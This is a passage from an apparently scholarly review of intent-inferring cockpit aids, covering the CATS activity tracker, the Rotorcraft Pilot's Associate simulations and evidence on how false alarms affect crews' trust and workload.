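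The order of the steps in a procedure comes from their conditions, since the tree does not list them in sequence as a script does. For example, the condition for pushing the VNAV button includes having the right altitude on the panel, so CATS does not predict the push until a pilot has set the altitude.

In *Analysis of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Data Using Model-Based Activity Tracking*, Callantine (2001) calls the model "memoryless" because it can generate predictions from a single snapshot of the context. This avoids much of the trouble OPAL had with abandoned plans, because a prediction disappears when the context no longer calls for it, even if the crew has done nothing to cancel it. But the model cannot represent a plan the crew made for reasons outside the flight plan and clearances.

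When a pilot acts, CATS checks the action against its predictions. If the action matches a prediction, CATS explains it at every level of the tree. For example, it interprets turning the altitude knob as setting a target altitude, which is part of navigating vertically.

If the action does not match, CATS waits for more data before judging it. In the 1999 version, it waits for a set period and then checks whether the action supports another mode that suits the same job and has since come into use. If so, CATS accepts the action as a valid alternative and drops its predictions for the expected mode. Otherwise, it reports a possible error. Unlike ACTIN, CATS chooses one explanation and corrects it later if necessary.

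CATS distinguishes three kinds of error. Suppose a controller clears the crew to climb to 16,000 feet:

- An omission is a predicted action that the crew does not perform in time, such as never setting the new altitude. CATS cancels the alert if the crew does something else that is valid.
- A commission is an action that the context does not justify, such as pushing VNAV before setting the altitude.
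- The right action with the wrong value, such as setting 15,000 feet, is a special kind of commission.

### A climb from 12,000 to 16,000 feet

In 2002, Callantine's *Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data* applied CATS to recordings from a Boeing 757 that NASA used for research. The aircraft's computers sampled its systems more than five times a second. They did not record air traffic clearances, so Callantine took those from observations made in the cockpit.

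In the published example, the aircraft is level at 12,000 feet in ALT HOLD when the crew receives clearance to climb to 16,000 feet. The sequence takes about 42 seconds.

| What the crew does | What CATS predicts | How CATS interprets the action |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes VNAV | Set the altitude | Waits, then flags an error |
| Starts turning the altitude knob | Set the altitude | Match, though the value is not yet right |
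| Pushes VNAV again before the setting is complete | Set the altitude | Waits, then flags an error |
| Finishes setting 16,000 feet | Set the altitude | Match |
| Pushes FL CH | Push VNAV | Waits, then accepts it as an alternative |
| Pushes FL CH again | Push VNAV | Accepts it as an alternative |
| Pushes VNAV during the climb | Push VNAV | Match |

CATS could not immediately interpret the first push of the VNAV button. A correct push would have engaged VNAV and started a climb. A little later, the data showed the aircraft still in ALT HOLD at 12,000 feet. In the tree, the button push was part of the activity "engage VNAV". VNAV had not engaged, so CATS flagged the push as an error.

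CATS had to treat the altitude knob differently because a pilot takes time to turn it. The setting was wrong while the numbers were still changing, but CATS did not count this as a wrong value because the pilot had only begun the action. A simpler program that compared every new setting with the clearance would have raised a false alarm each time a pilot turned the knob.

CATS accepted FL CH, even though VNAV was the preferred mode in its model, because FL CH engaged and suited the cleared climb. Callantine suggests that the second press was "insurance", to make sure that some mode engaged. That is plausible, but CATS established only that both presses were consistent with the mode now controlling the aircraft.

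Callantine says that the errors in no way compromised safety, and the crew was climbing as cleared within a minute. They were errors only by the model's standard. Strict procedures would have been unreasonable on these test flights, so Callantine used a set of preferred procedures that the pilots were not required to follow. The example shows that CATS could find unscripted mistakes in real flight data, but it covers less than a minute of flying, which is too little to show how many mistakes CATS missed or how many correct actions it flagged.

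CATS processed the data 12 to 22 times faster than real time on a Sun workstation, so speed was a much smaller obstacle than it had been for Pilot's Associate. However, CATS was doing a much narrower job.

### Ten pilots and 2,078 actions

The broader evidence comes from an earlier experiment that Callantine and colleagues describe in their 1999 report. Ten airline pilots qualified on the 757/767 each flew five scenarios in a simulator while GT-CATS tracked them in real time. The two captains and eight first officers averaged about three years on the aircraft. The simulator ran on a workstation with three screens, and the pilots worked the controls with a mouse.

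Each scenario ran from take-off to clearance for the final approach but skipped the uneventful part of the cruise. The researchers chose clearances that would make pilots use a range of modes. For example, on one flight from Atlanta to Birmingham, the controller interrupted a descent at 5,000 feet because of crossing traffic. No clearance required the pilots to reprogram the flight management system, because the simulator could not handle the more complex inputs.

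The 50 flights produced 2,078 pilot actions. Mitchell, in *Human-Centered Design of Human-Computer-Human Dialogs in Aerospace Systems*, gives the preliminary results from September 1995:

| Result | Share of actions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and explained at once | 51% | 1,060 |
| Explained after revision | 29% | 600 |
| Not understood | 20% | 415 |

GT-CATS therefore explained about 80% of the actions, close to ACTIN's overall agreement with satellite operators' own explanations, but the two tests measured different things. The GT-CATS researchers relied mainly on the autopilot's state to decide which mode an action supported, although pilots also explained actions whose purpose was not obvious. This standard is more objective but less demanding as a test of intent, because it can show that a pilot pressed a button to engage FL CH but not why the pilot wanted that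 mode.

The 51% and the 29% also have different practical value. An aid that prepares a display or reminds a pilot of the next step needs a prediction before the pilot acts. The revised explanations came afterwards, once the autopilot's state had helped reveal the pilot's choice, but they are still useful for error detection because they prevent false alarms about valid alternatives.

The share of pilot actions that GT-CATS predicted in advance depends partly on the model's preferred mode. In many of the low-altitude climbs, the model specified VNAV although the researchers thought pilots were likely to choose FL CH, so they expected GT-CATS to need its revision step there. A model closer to what pilots usually do might have predicted more actions but would have been less useful for teaching the airline's preferred method.

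Mitchell's breakdown of the 20% of actions that GT-CATS failed to interpret is more worrying for using the method to give warnings. Only 3% of those actions, or about a dozen, were pilot errors. Another 74% came from faults in the model or other problems that the researchers thought they could easily correct, and 23% needed further work. If an aid had warned the pilot about every one of these actions, about 97% of its warnings would have been false.

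The actual rate would have differed, because the group also includes actions that GT-CATS explained wrongly and would not have flagged. But the calculation shows how hard it is to detect rare errors. Even if the researchers had fixed every easy problem without creating new ones, only about one in nine of the remaining actions would have been real errors. The corrections were also based on these same flights, so only a test on new flights could show how well they worked.

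### Aids, training and recorded flights

Callantine later built a prototype cockpit aid, the Task Caddy, that used CATS's predictions and interpretations. *An intelligent aid for flight deck procedure performance* (Callantine, 1999) describes its purpose as helping crews carry out procedures. CATS suited this purpose because it could supply the next preferred action and judge the last one.

Some evidence already suggested that such help could work. Callantine and colleagues describe an earlier aid by Hammer, Rouse and Rouse that matched crews' actions to stored procedures and dimmed each step on a display once the crew had done it. The evaluation used simulator data from four two-person crews, who flew one normal flight and two with failures. Compared with paper checklists, the aid virtually eliminated procedural errors. However, the sample was small, and a program has much less room to misinterpret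 checklist steps than a choice of autoflight modes.

Training was another planned use of CATS. The Georgia Tech group had built the VNAV Tutor, which taught vertical navigation on the same simulator, and tested it with five pilots who were moving to a glass cockpit for the first time. The pilots learned which actions to take but were worse at finding the information that would confirm VNAV was doing what they wanted. Mitchell's group planned a more capable tutor that would use CATS to represent both an expert's actions and the student's.

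Activity tracking fits training well because the student is supposed to be following the standard procedure. If the student departs from it, the tutor has good reason to ask why, and a mistaken correction does little harm in a simulator. Callantine also proposed using recorded crew errors as lessons, so that other pilots could fly through the same situations.

Airlines could find those errors by running CATS on the flight data they already collect. Their existing software detects deviations, such as an aircraft flying outside its normal speed range, but gives limited information about the causes. It also misses procedural errors that cause no deviation.

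Callantine's 2001 paper illustrates the difference with an arrival from a NASA simulation. The controller clears the crew for the first part of the route and tells them to expect a particular path to the runway. The crew should load the expected path but leave a gap between it and the cleared route. If they close the gap early and the clearance for the expected path doesn't come in time, the autopilot will turn the aircraft towards the runway when it should be holding its heading.

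Software that checks only for deviations would detect the unwanted turn. CATS could trace the problem back to when the crew closed the gap, because the conditions for that action require the second clearance. It could also detect the early programming on a flight where the clearance arrived in time and the aircraft stayed on its proper path.

To do this, an airline would need to record more than it usually did, including pilots' actions, the state of the flight management system and the text of clearances. Callantine could not have used the 757 recordings to find this error, because they lacked the keypad entries pilots use to program a route.

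Researchers used the same method to study new cockpit procedures. *Online Analysis of High Fidelity Simulation Data* (Callantine, 2000) describes running CATS during a simulation so that observers could notice problems as they happened and replay them later. *Detecting and Simulating Pilot Errors for Safety Enhancement* (Callantine, 2003) extends the work to models that simulate errors, to find out how those errors might affect new air traffic systems.

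### What the method assumes about the crew's goal

CATS gets the crew's goal from the flight plan and clearances. Callantine and colleagues state the assumption that if operators are well trained and motivated, the constraints on the aircraft define their objectives. The program then uses the crew's actions to infer which plan they are following to meet those objectives, but not to check whether they have different objectives.

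CATS has an advantage when the crew has misunderstood its instructions, because it takes the goal from the controller's clearance and the crew's mistake does not change it. Suppose a controller clears the aircraft to 16,000 feet, but the pilots hear 15,000 and set that altitude. A program that inferred the goal from the altitude setting would take it to be 15,000 feet and might help the pilots fly there. CATS would compare the setting with the clearance and report that the value is wrong.

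The same feature is a problem when the crew has a good reason to depart from the clearance. A pilot might have to climb to avoid another aircraft while still under an instruction to descend. Unless CATS received a new target, it would keep predicting the descent. It could then report the climb as an error of commission and the missing descent as an error of omission, although the pilot was right to climb.

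A pilot in that situation may also switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. In the 2002 model, the pilot should configure the autopilot whenever it is off and the aircraft is more than 1,000 feet above the ground, so CATS could predict that the pilot should turn it back on in the middle of the manoeuvre. The 727 project's difficulty with hand-flying would also return, because the model does not describe in detail what the pilot is doing with the controls.

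As with the Hazard Monitor, engineers could write exceptions for collision warnings, engine failures and other emergencies, but only for those they anticipated and the computer could detect from its data. The German assistants CASSY and CAMA were designed to distinguish a pilot's error from a change of intent. CATS allows for alternative modes but has no comparable step for deciding whether the crew has adopted a new goal.

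The computer's information can also be wrong or out of date. If a controller changes a clearance by voice and nobody enters the change, CATS will check the crew's actions against the old clearance. GT-CATS was designed for clearances sent as digital messages, which would avoid this problem only if controllers sent every change that way.

Govindaraj and Mitchell list another assumption, that the automation always works as advertised. CATS relied on this assumption when it treated VNAV's failure to engage after the first press as evidence of a pilot error. The conclusion was right in that case, because the altitude was not set. If the pilot had done everything correctly and a fault had stopped VNAV from engaging, the same reasoning would have wrongly attributed the failure to the pilot.

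Even on a normal flight, it is difficult to judge whether a crew should reprogram the flight management system or choose a simpler mode, because the choice depends on how much time they have. Callantine points out that pilots probably judge this differently, depending on what else they have to do and how quickly they think they or their colleague can make the entries. CATS used simple rules of thumb, so its assessment could differ from a crew's sensible decision about its own workload.

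NASA's *Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS)* describes the model as representing "the preferred way to control the system". An airline reviewing recorded flights can ask the pilots why they departed from that preference before calling it an error. A live warning gives the crew no chance to explain, and in an emergency they would have to deal with a false alarm as well as the problem that made them depart from the preferred way.

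## Crew intent estimation in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate simulations, 1993–1999

CATS could recognise different ways of following a clearance, but it could not recognise that a crew had adopted a new goal. A military helicopter crew may change goals within seconds if it comes under fire. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an associate system for two-pilot attack and scout helicopters, included a program called the Crew Intent Estimator to detect such changes.

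McDonnell Douglas won the contract and merged with Boeing soon after. The work took six years and cost $80 million, Lopez reported in Flight International. It ended in 1999 with flight tests in a modified Apache, including more than 91 sorties in Arizona, according to Boeing (1999).

The most informative evidence about intent comes from a simulation that Boeing ran at Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Miller, who worked for Honeywell, and Matthew Hannen, who worked for Boeing, describe the system and the test. They had helped to develop the system they were assessing.

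### A task list that the crew's behaviour could change

The software contained a network that modeled every task a crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative ways of performing each one. Each flight began with a version of this network that represented the mission plan. Every task had starting and ending conditions, which a pilot's action or an outside event could meet. The network could therefore show at any moment which tasks were active, which should come next and which the crew had finished.

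Like the Georgia Tech programs, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate used events to work out what the crew should be doing. Its Crew Intent Estimator also compared the pilots' actions and outside events with the mission plan, and used stored knowledge about goals and side effects to work out whether the crew was still following that plan or trying something else. If the crew was trying something else, the estimator could change the list of active tasks to match.

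Army aviation was well suited to intent estimation. Miller and Hannen write that planners have worked out procedures at every level, from overall strategy to single missions, and that pilots train in them extensively. A crew surprised by the enemy will usually fall back on that training. According to Andes and Rouse, structured tasks make intent easier to infer, so a surprised helicopter crew's intentions may be easier to infer than those of a fighter pilot inventing a manoeuvre.

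### Inferring a threat that the sensors cannot see

One task in the network was "actions on contact", the crew's immediate response to meeting an enemy. It could include manoeuvring to avoid detection, scanning with the sensors and sending headquarters a short "spot report". When the aircraft's sensors detected an unexpected threat, the network started this task without inferring anything about the pilots.

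Sensors can be wrong, and in the 1990s they could not detect small-arms fire at all. If soldiers on the ground fired rifles at the helicopter, the crew might see or hear the shots while the computer had no data indicating an enemy. Without another source of information, the computer would keep supporting a routine flight along the planned route.

The Crew Intent Estimator used the crew's response as evidence of enemy contact. On contact, the pilot may start to manoeuvre evasively, the crew may swing a weapon to a new direction, and the pattern of communications may change. Each of these could have another explanation, since a pilot might turn sharply to avoid a hill, or a crew member might move a weapon to check it. The estimator therefore compared the whole pattern with a stored template of how crews behave on contact. If the pattern matched, the estimator made "actions on contact" an active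 task, even if no sensor had reported a threat.

McCoy and Boys had proposed this kind of reasoning in the 1980s, working back from the pilot's behaviour to the situation the pilot must believe they are in. They also wanted to compare that situation with the sensor data and treat a mismatch as a possible sign of a wrong inference. But the Associate's designers expected a mismatch with small-arms fire, so the crew's behaviour had to count for more than the lack of a sensor report. As a result, the sensor data could not show that an alarm was false.

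Miller and Hannen do not explain how much of the pattern had to be present or whether its order mattered. For the mechanism, they cite Andes's 1997 paper, *Assuring Human-Centeredness in Intelligent Rotorcraft Cockpits*. Andes had earlier written with Rouse about adaptive aiding.

The template could also match a crew carrying out a deliberate attack. Such a crew also manoeuvres and points its weapons, but it has not been surprised and does not need help reacting. After the simulation, the developers listed three things to improve before the flight tests, one of which was to stop "actions on contact" from starting during a deliberate attack. They proposed either distinguishing the two intentions better or blocking the task in that situation.

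### From active tasks to screens

The Cockpit Information Manager used the list of active tasks to arrange the cockpit displays. Each pilot had three screens that could show different pages, such as a map, a sensor picture or the state of the weapons. The program chose the pages, the symbols on them, the position of pop-up windows, and the area and scale of the map.

Miller and Hannen illustrate this with a scenario lasting about two minutes. A crew on its way to a reconnaissance area meets an unexpected threat, decides to attack it, and then leaves.

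| Active task | What the Cockpit Information Manager does |
|---|---|
| Fly to the area | Shows a wide stretch of map with the route and navigation points |
| Actions on contact | Shows a sensor page, the map and a flight page; zooms in on the threat; replaces navigation symbols with threat symbols |
| Attack | Replaces the copilot's flight page with a weapons page; places a window about the recommended firing position where it hides as little as possible |
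| Leave the area | Brings back the navigation symbols |

In this scenario, the sensors detect the threat and start "actions on contact", but nothing outside the aircraft shows that the crew has decided to attack. The Crew Intent Estimator has to infer this decision from what the pilots do, and the weapons page appears as a result.

The link from tasks to displays resembles the use of information needs in Pilot's Associate. Before a mission, a designer recorded what information each task required, which displays could supply it, and where pilots preferred to see it. The Cockpit Information Manager then searched for a display arrangement, meeting the most important needs first. It estimated the resulting workload and scored each arrangement, penalizing unmet needs and unstable displays. It kept improving the arrangement until time ran out, then used the best one found.

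The program applied another penalty for showing information where the pilot would not expect it. Funk and Miller explain in *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition* that the program could still go against the pilot's expectations if the benefit was large enough. It recalculated the cockpit configuration every time the active tasks changed, but only occasionally changed what the crew saw.

With this design, if the system wrongly inferred "actions on contact", it could remove the navigation symbols and the wide map while the pilot was still following the route. This would be a nuisance, and could be more serious at low altitude, but the pilot could restore the display.

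The full design also let the program decide who should do a task. For example, the pilots could approve three options in advance for the spot report: the copilot does it, the automation does it with the copilot's approval, or the automation does it alone. Under the last option, a false alarm could in principle have caused the automation to send headquarters a report of an enemy contact that had not happened.

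### A display the crew could correct

Apache crews already spent nearly a third of their time, by one informal estimate, communicating and coordinating about what they were doing and what they meant to do next. The designers added a small display that also let the pilots check and correct the computer.

The display had four buttons with illuminated text, at the upper right of each pilot's main instrument panel. The text gave the current mission context and the most important task for each of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. The computer inferred all four. If one was wrong, a pilot could press its button to override it and enter another task.

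The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate might change the mission context to "actions on contact" when the crew has seen the enemy but intends to fly past. The pilots could read the inferred task and replace it. In an earlier associate, they would have noticed only that the map had changed and had to guess why. Miller and Dorneich compare replacing the task to telling a human copilot that you don't intend to attack and would like them to stop helping you do so.

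Miller and Hannen say this direct way of seeing and correcting the inference was new to associate systems, and they were especially interested in what pilots would think of it. Miller and others later drew design rules from the helicopter display.

### Four crews, with and without the associate

Eight pilots took part in the 1998 simulation, in four crews that trained and flew together. Over two weeks, the pilots averaged 13.9 hours of classroom training and 10.8 hours in the simulator. The cockpit was a full copy of the real one, inside a dome that showed the outside view. People played the operations centre, the friendly artillery and up to three accompanying helicopters, and could send the crew new orders during a mission.

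Each crew flew 14 part-missions of 20 to 50 minutes, seven with the associate and seven without. Each part-mission exercised a particular function, so the stories were sometimes fragmentary. Each crew also flew four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, two with the associate and two without. In the full missions, crews had realistic objectives and could pursue them however they thought best.

The cockpit without the associate still had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, so the associate had to improve on a cockpit that was already better than what crews had before. Heers and Casper (1998), in *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation*, compared this equipment with more basic equipment in a separate simulation for the same programme. Four crews reported lower workload and better awareness of the situation with the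 advanced equipment.

Time and money limited what the developers could include. They had built intent estimation only for "actions on contact," so the simulated system could not have inferred every change in the two-minute scenario. They had not implemented the function that assigned tasks to people or automation, so if the Cockpit Information Manager misread the crew's intent, it could change the screens but could not hand one of the crew's tasks to the automation.

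### How pilots rated the inference

The pilots filled in a questionnaire after their last full mission in each condition. They answered by marking a line from 1 to 5, with a verbal label at each whole number. These were the average ratings that concerned intent:

| What pilots rated | Average | Meaning on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Starting "actions on contact" when it was appropriate | 4.15 | Just above "frequently" |
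| Starting it when the pilot meant to continue past the threat | 2.40 | Between "seldom" and "now and then" |
| Displaying the mission context | 4.4 | Above "of considerable use" |
| Displaying the pilot's task | 4.3 | Above "of considerable use" |
| Displaying the copilot's task | 4.3 | Above "of considerable use" |
| Displaying the associate's task | 4.0 | "Of considerable use" |

The pilots thought that the system usually recognised contact with an enemy and sometimes inferred a response they did not intend. These impressions can't be converted into an error rate, because Miller and Hannen do not report how many times crews meant to respond to a threat and how many times they did not. Suppose a crew meant to respond to 5 threats and fly past 20 others, and the system reacted to 4 from each group. A pilot could fairly say that it "frequently" recognised an intended response and "seldom"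 inferred an unintended one, yet half of its eight reactions would have been false alarms.

The ratings also do not measure the Crew Intent Estimator alone. The 4.15 rating covers occasions when either the crew's intent or the mission context called for "actions on contact". If the sensors had already detected the enemy, the task network would have started the task without the estimator, so a pilot could rate the system highly even if the template for small-arms fire had never worked.

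Some of the false alarms may likewise have come from the sensor rule rather than from misread behaviour. The rule started "actions on contact" whenever an unexpected threat appeared, but a crew might see the threat and choose to ignore it. To count the estimator's own errors, the developers would have needed a record of what started the task each time and the pilots' account of what they had intended. The Georgia Tech group had made that kind of comparison for satellite operators ten years earlier.

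The high ratings for the task display are easier to interpret because they concern its usefulness, which the pilots were well placed to judge. The ratings were high even though some pilots complained that they had not had enough training with the display. But they don't show whether pilots valued reading the inferred tasks or being able to correct them, and the paper doesn't report how often pilots pressed a button.

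### How pilots rated the displays

Before the test, the developers set an average rating of 3.5 as the threshold for a satisfactory display function, and three of the four functions reached it. The ratings are not strictly comparable, because pilots rated the usefulness of page selection, symbol selection and window placement, but for the automatic map they rated their own situational awareness. After the test, the developers planned to make window positions more accurate and predictable, and to control the map's area and scale more finely.

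On average, pilots said they had to override or correct the displays between "seldom" and "now and then". Symbol selection needed the fewest corrections. Pilots also said the Cockpit Information Manager frequently provided the right information at the right time, and its behaviour was almost always predictable.

Most of this success probably depended little on inferring a change of intent. For every task except "actions on contact", the software relied on the mission plan and the conditions in the task network. As long as the crew kept to a planned task, the Cockpit Information Manager could choose a suitable map without inferring anything about the crew beyond what was in the plan.

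The pilots could switch off any of these functions through a settings page, before or during a mission. All eight pilots left every function on throughout their full missions, even though they had noticed false alarms and had sometimes corrected the displays. This is stronger evidence of acceptance than a questionnaire, because pilots who found the aid a hindrance could easily have switched it off.

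The pilots' choice is limited evidence because they were there to evaluate the associate, which may have made them reluctant to turn parts of it off, and they used it in only two full missions each. False alarms also did little harm, since they mostly meant an unwanted page or symbol. Miller and Hannen suggest that predictable behaviour and the task display may have made pilots more tolerant of mistakes. That is plausible, but the simulation could not test it because no crew flew with the associate and without the display. The result does count against the idea that pilots will reject an aid simply because it sometimes misreads their intent, though evidence from other systems is needed too.

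### Workload and performance

The pilots rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers six aspects of workload. The average was 57 points without the associate and 46 with it, a statistically significant difference. Ratings did not differ significantly between pilots and copilots. However, the analysis treated the eight pilots' ratings as independent, although they came from only four crews, whose members flew the same missions and could have influenced each other's ratings.

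The largest reported reductions were in demands that a better-arranged cockpit should relieve. Time pressure fell from 62 points to 46, effort from 63 to 49, and physical demand from 54 to 40. Mental demand also fell significantly. Frustration fell from 53 to 46, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. It might have risen if misread intentions had constantly irritated the pilots.

Only the pilots' rating of their own performance showed no significant difference. It averaged 35 without the associate and 42 with it. Higher numbers mean worse performance on the standard version of this scale, so if the developers used that version, the average rating was slightly worse with the associate.

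The results were more favourable on a separate set of questions, in which pilots rated their effectiveness in four kinds of mission task. The average rating was just over half a point higher with the associate on a five-point scale. Miller and Hannen suggest that on the workload questionnaire, pilots judged themselves against what they should have achieved with the cockpit they had, so a better cockpit would also have raised their standard. This could explain the discrepancy, but the developers proposed it after seeing the results and had no direct evidence for it.

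The lower workload also cannot be credited to intent estimation, because the associate included other programs that combined sensor data, assessed threats, and planned routes and attacks. A crew may have worked less hard because the computer suggested a good route, whether or not it had inferred what they were trying to do. Separating these effects would have required a condition with everything running except the Crew Intent Estimator.

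Miller and Hannen wrote that they were still analysing objective performance data and would report them in a later paper. Two papers followed at the American Helicopter Society's forum in May 1999. *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation*, by Benes and Robertson, presented Boeing's test results, and *The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Cockpit Information Manager*, by Miller, Hannen and Guerlain, described the interface work. In 2001, Funk and Miller cited the interface paper for acceptable usability and lower workload, but conceded that the system had tracked the pilots' intent imperfectly.

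In 2006, Miller and Dorneich wrote that associate systems had shown they could improve human performance as well as reduce workload. They cited Miller and Hannen's *The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate* (1999), a longer journal article on the same interface, but gave no performance figures. Neither retrospective gives a measured accuracy rate for the Crew Intent Estimator.

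## How misread intent affects crews and their acceptance of aiding

People often explain the slow progress of intent-driven aids by saying that the computer misread pilots and crews rejected it. The argument has five steps:

1. The computer sometimes infers the wrong goal.
2. It then changes a display or takes over a task, often when the crew is busy.
3. The crew learns to keep an eye on it.
4. Watching and correcting it takes more effort than it saves.
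5. The crew switches it off.

There is good evidence that decision aids misread pilots' intent, and good reason to expect these errors at busy moments. The evidence that the errors leave crews worse off is mixed, and there is little evidence that crews switch the aid off.

### Why rare goals produce false alarms

A program can be accurate overall and still be wrong most of the times it acts, if the goal it looks for is rare. Suppose it checks 1,000 moments for signs that a helicopter crew is reacting to an enemy, and the crew is doing so in 20 of them. With a hit rate of 95%, the program recognises 19 of the 20. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also wrongly infers the goal in 49 of the other 980 moments. It therefore acts 68 times and is right 19 times, or 28%.

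The program classified 950 of the 1,000 moments correctly, so its designer could truthfully call it 95% accurate. The crew would mostly notice the 49 times it wrongly inferred that they were reacting to an enemy. If they had been reacting to an enemy in 200 moments instead of 20, the same program would have been right in 190 of the 230 cases where it inferred a reaction, or 83%. The difference comes entirely from the higher prior probability of a reaction in Bayes' rule.

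Emergencies are rare, so the goals a pilot most needs help with are often the hardest to infer without false alarms. Air traffic control has the same difficulty with alerts that two aircraft are about to come too close. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 such alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, 313 of which experts judged false.

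For half of its detections to be correct, the program in the example would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1.9% without losing any hits. Designers usually lower the rate by making the program wait for more evidence, but then it recognises some goals too late or not at all.

### How sure the program should be before it acts

Whether 28% is good enough depends on what the program does next. Let p be the probability that the inferred goal is right. If it is right, acting brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing. If it is wrong, acting has a cost C. The average gain from acting is:

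p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is greater than zero only if:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that zooming the map in on a threat saves the crew 4 units of effort when they are reacting to an enemy and takes 1 unit to undo when they are not. Zooming then saves effort on average if the program is right more than 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, of the time, so a program that is right 28% of the time should change the map. Over its 68 triggers, the crew would save 76 units and spend 49 undoing wrong zooms.

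The program might also send headquarters a report of the enemy contact. Suppose a correct report again saves 4 units, but a false one loses 36 because it could send other crews to the wrong place. The threshold is now 36 ÷ 40, or 90%. The same 68 triggers would save 76 units and lose 1,764. A designer who used one threshold for both functions would either withhold useful maps or send false reports.

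The British aircrew who assessed the Mission Management Aid seem to have reasoned similarly, since they gave it full autonomy for basic monitoring but not for route changes.

### Errors at busy moments

An error also does more harm at some points in a flight than at others. An unwanted map change is a small nuisance in a quiet cruise and a larger one at low altitude among hills. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe an "escalation principle" in which people have to monitor, communicate and work out more as a situation becomes more unusual or moves faster. Any extra work that a computer creates tends to arrive at these busy times. One complaint they heard from pilots was "Stop interrupting me while I am busy."

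Intent inference is especially prone to this problem. The computer has little to infer while a crew follows its plan, but a crew that has just met an enemy or lost an engine may change its goal within seconds. The computer then has the least evidence about the new goal, and the crew has the least time to correct a wrong inference. In the Pilot's Associate replay, for example, the display zoomed in on an incoming missile when the pilot also needed to follow his own attack.

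The display rules caused that fault, so it illustrates the effects of a badly timed change but doesn't indicate how often misread intent causes one. The helicopter software reduced the risk by penalising unstable displays, and pilots using it reported no more frustration with the associate than without it.

### Whether crews have to watch the aid

The threshold formula treats each error as a separate event, but a crew may use the aid differently after seeing several. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the aid gives an alert, from reliance, which means trusting that nothing is wrong when it is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance, and misses to reduce only reliance.

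Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. One group had no aid. The other three had a spoken alert for gauge failures, which was perfect for one group, prone to false alarms for another and prone to misses for the third. Half of the 80 test trials contained a failure. The alert prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one.

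| Group | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|
| No aid | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect aid | 0.42 seconds |
| Aid prone to misses | 0.88 seconds |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 1.91 seconds |

Students whose aid gave false alarms were slower than those with no aid, and they detected failures less accurately. While the alert was silent, they also followed the target less well than the perfect-aid group, even though their aid never missed a failure. They had apparently stopped trusting its silence as well as its alerts. Misses did less damage, and students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid.

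Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had seen signs of the same effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Eye tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

Air traffic controllers coped much better with false alarms in real work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed 495 alerts, of which 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. A companion paper by Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts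 in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also found no link between a facility's false-alert rate and how often aircraft came too close.

The controllers were already watching the traffic, so checking an alert probably took them little extra effort. The students had to leave one demanding task to do another, and their alert sounded in 72 of 80 trials. Crews are therefore most likely to suffer from false alarms that are frequent and hard to check.

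Pilots have an advantage over both groups when a computer misreads their intent, because they know what they are trying to do and can tell whether the inference is right without checking a gauge. But they must first know what the computer has inferred, and if no display shows this, they have to work it out from changes on the screens. The student experiment may therefore overstate the work of monitoring an aid that displays its inferences, and is a better guide to one that doesn't.

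### Whether the extra work outweighs the help

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that an aid may be worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70–75%. The student experiment fits this estimate, since both of its faulty aids were right in 60% of trials. But a single reliability figure is a poor measure of how well an aid infers rare goals. The program that was right in only 28% of its interventions would score well above the threshold, because it correctly did nothing in 931 other moments.

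Checking an aid can also be worth the effort, as it was for the cadets who double-checked the planning done by ALLY, an associate system for satellite controllers.

Whether false alarms or misses do more harm depends partly on the job. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do, the opposite of what the student experiment might suggest. When a computer checks pills, a false alarm may cause only a minor disruption, while a miss could let a dispensing error through. A false alarm in a cockpit may do as little harm if it only adds a symbol to a map, but not if it takes a task away from the pilot.

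The helicopter simulation is the best evidence that an aid that infers intent can help crews more than its errors hinder them, because crews reported a lower workload despite the false alarms. However, the associate's other functions may have saved enough work to offset any added by misread intent.

### Whether crews switch it off

People may keep using an aid that they don't fully trust. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment in which the correlation between people's trust in an automated adviser and how often they followed its advice was only 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in compliance. Participants followed the advice in 75% of the ordinary trials and in 68% of those where it was wrong.

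The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System can take the controls from the pilot and fly an F-16 away from the ground when it predicts a crash. *Distrust of Automation* (2017), an Air Force presentation, reports "fierce resistance" from pilots to the system, which had been in development since at least 1983. The Air Force installed it on its F-16s anyway, and by 2017 had confirmed that it had saved aircraft four times.

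The system predicts collisions rather than inferring goals, but it can in effect misjudge what a pilot is going to do, for example by pulling up when the pilot is deliberately flying low and about to climb. According to the abstract of *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, by Lyons, Ho and colleagues, test pilots' trust in the system depended on avoiding nuisance activations, on manoeuvres that resembled what the pilot would have done, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. These findings fit the high threshold that the formula gives for taking over a task. But the presentation does not attribute pilots' early resistance to errors they had experienced, and they may have objected to losing control at all.

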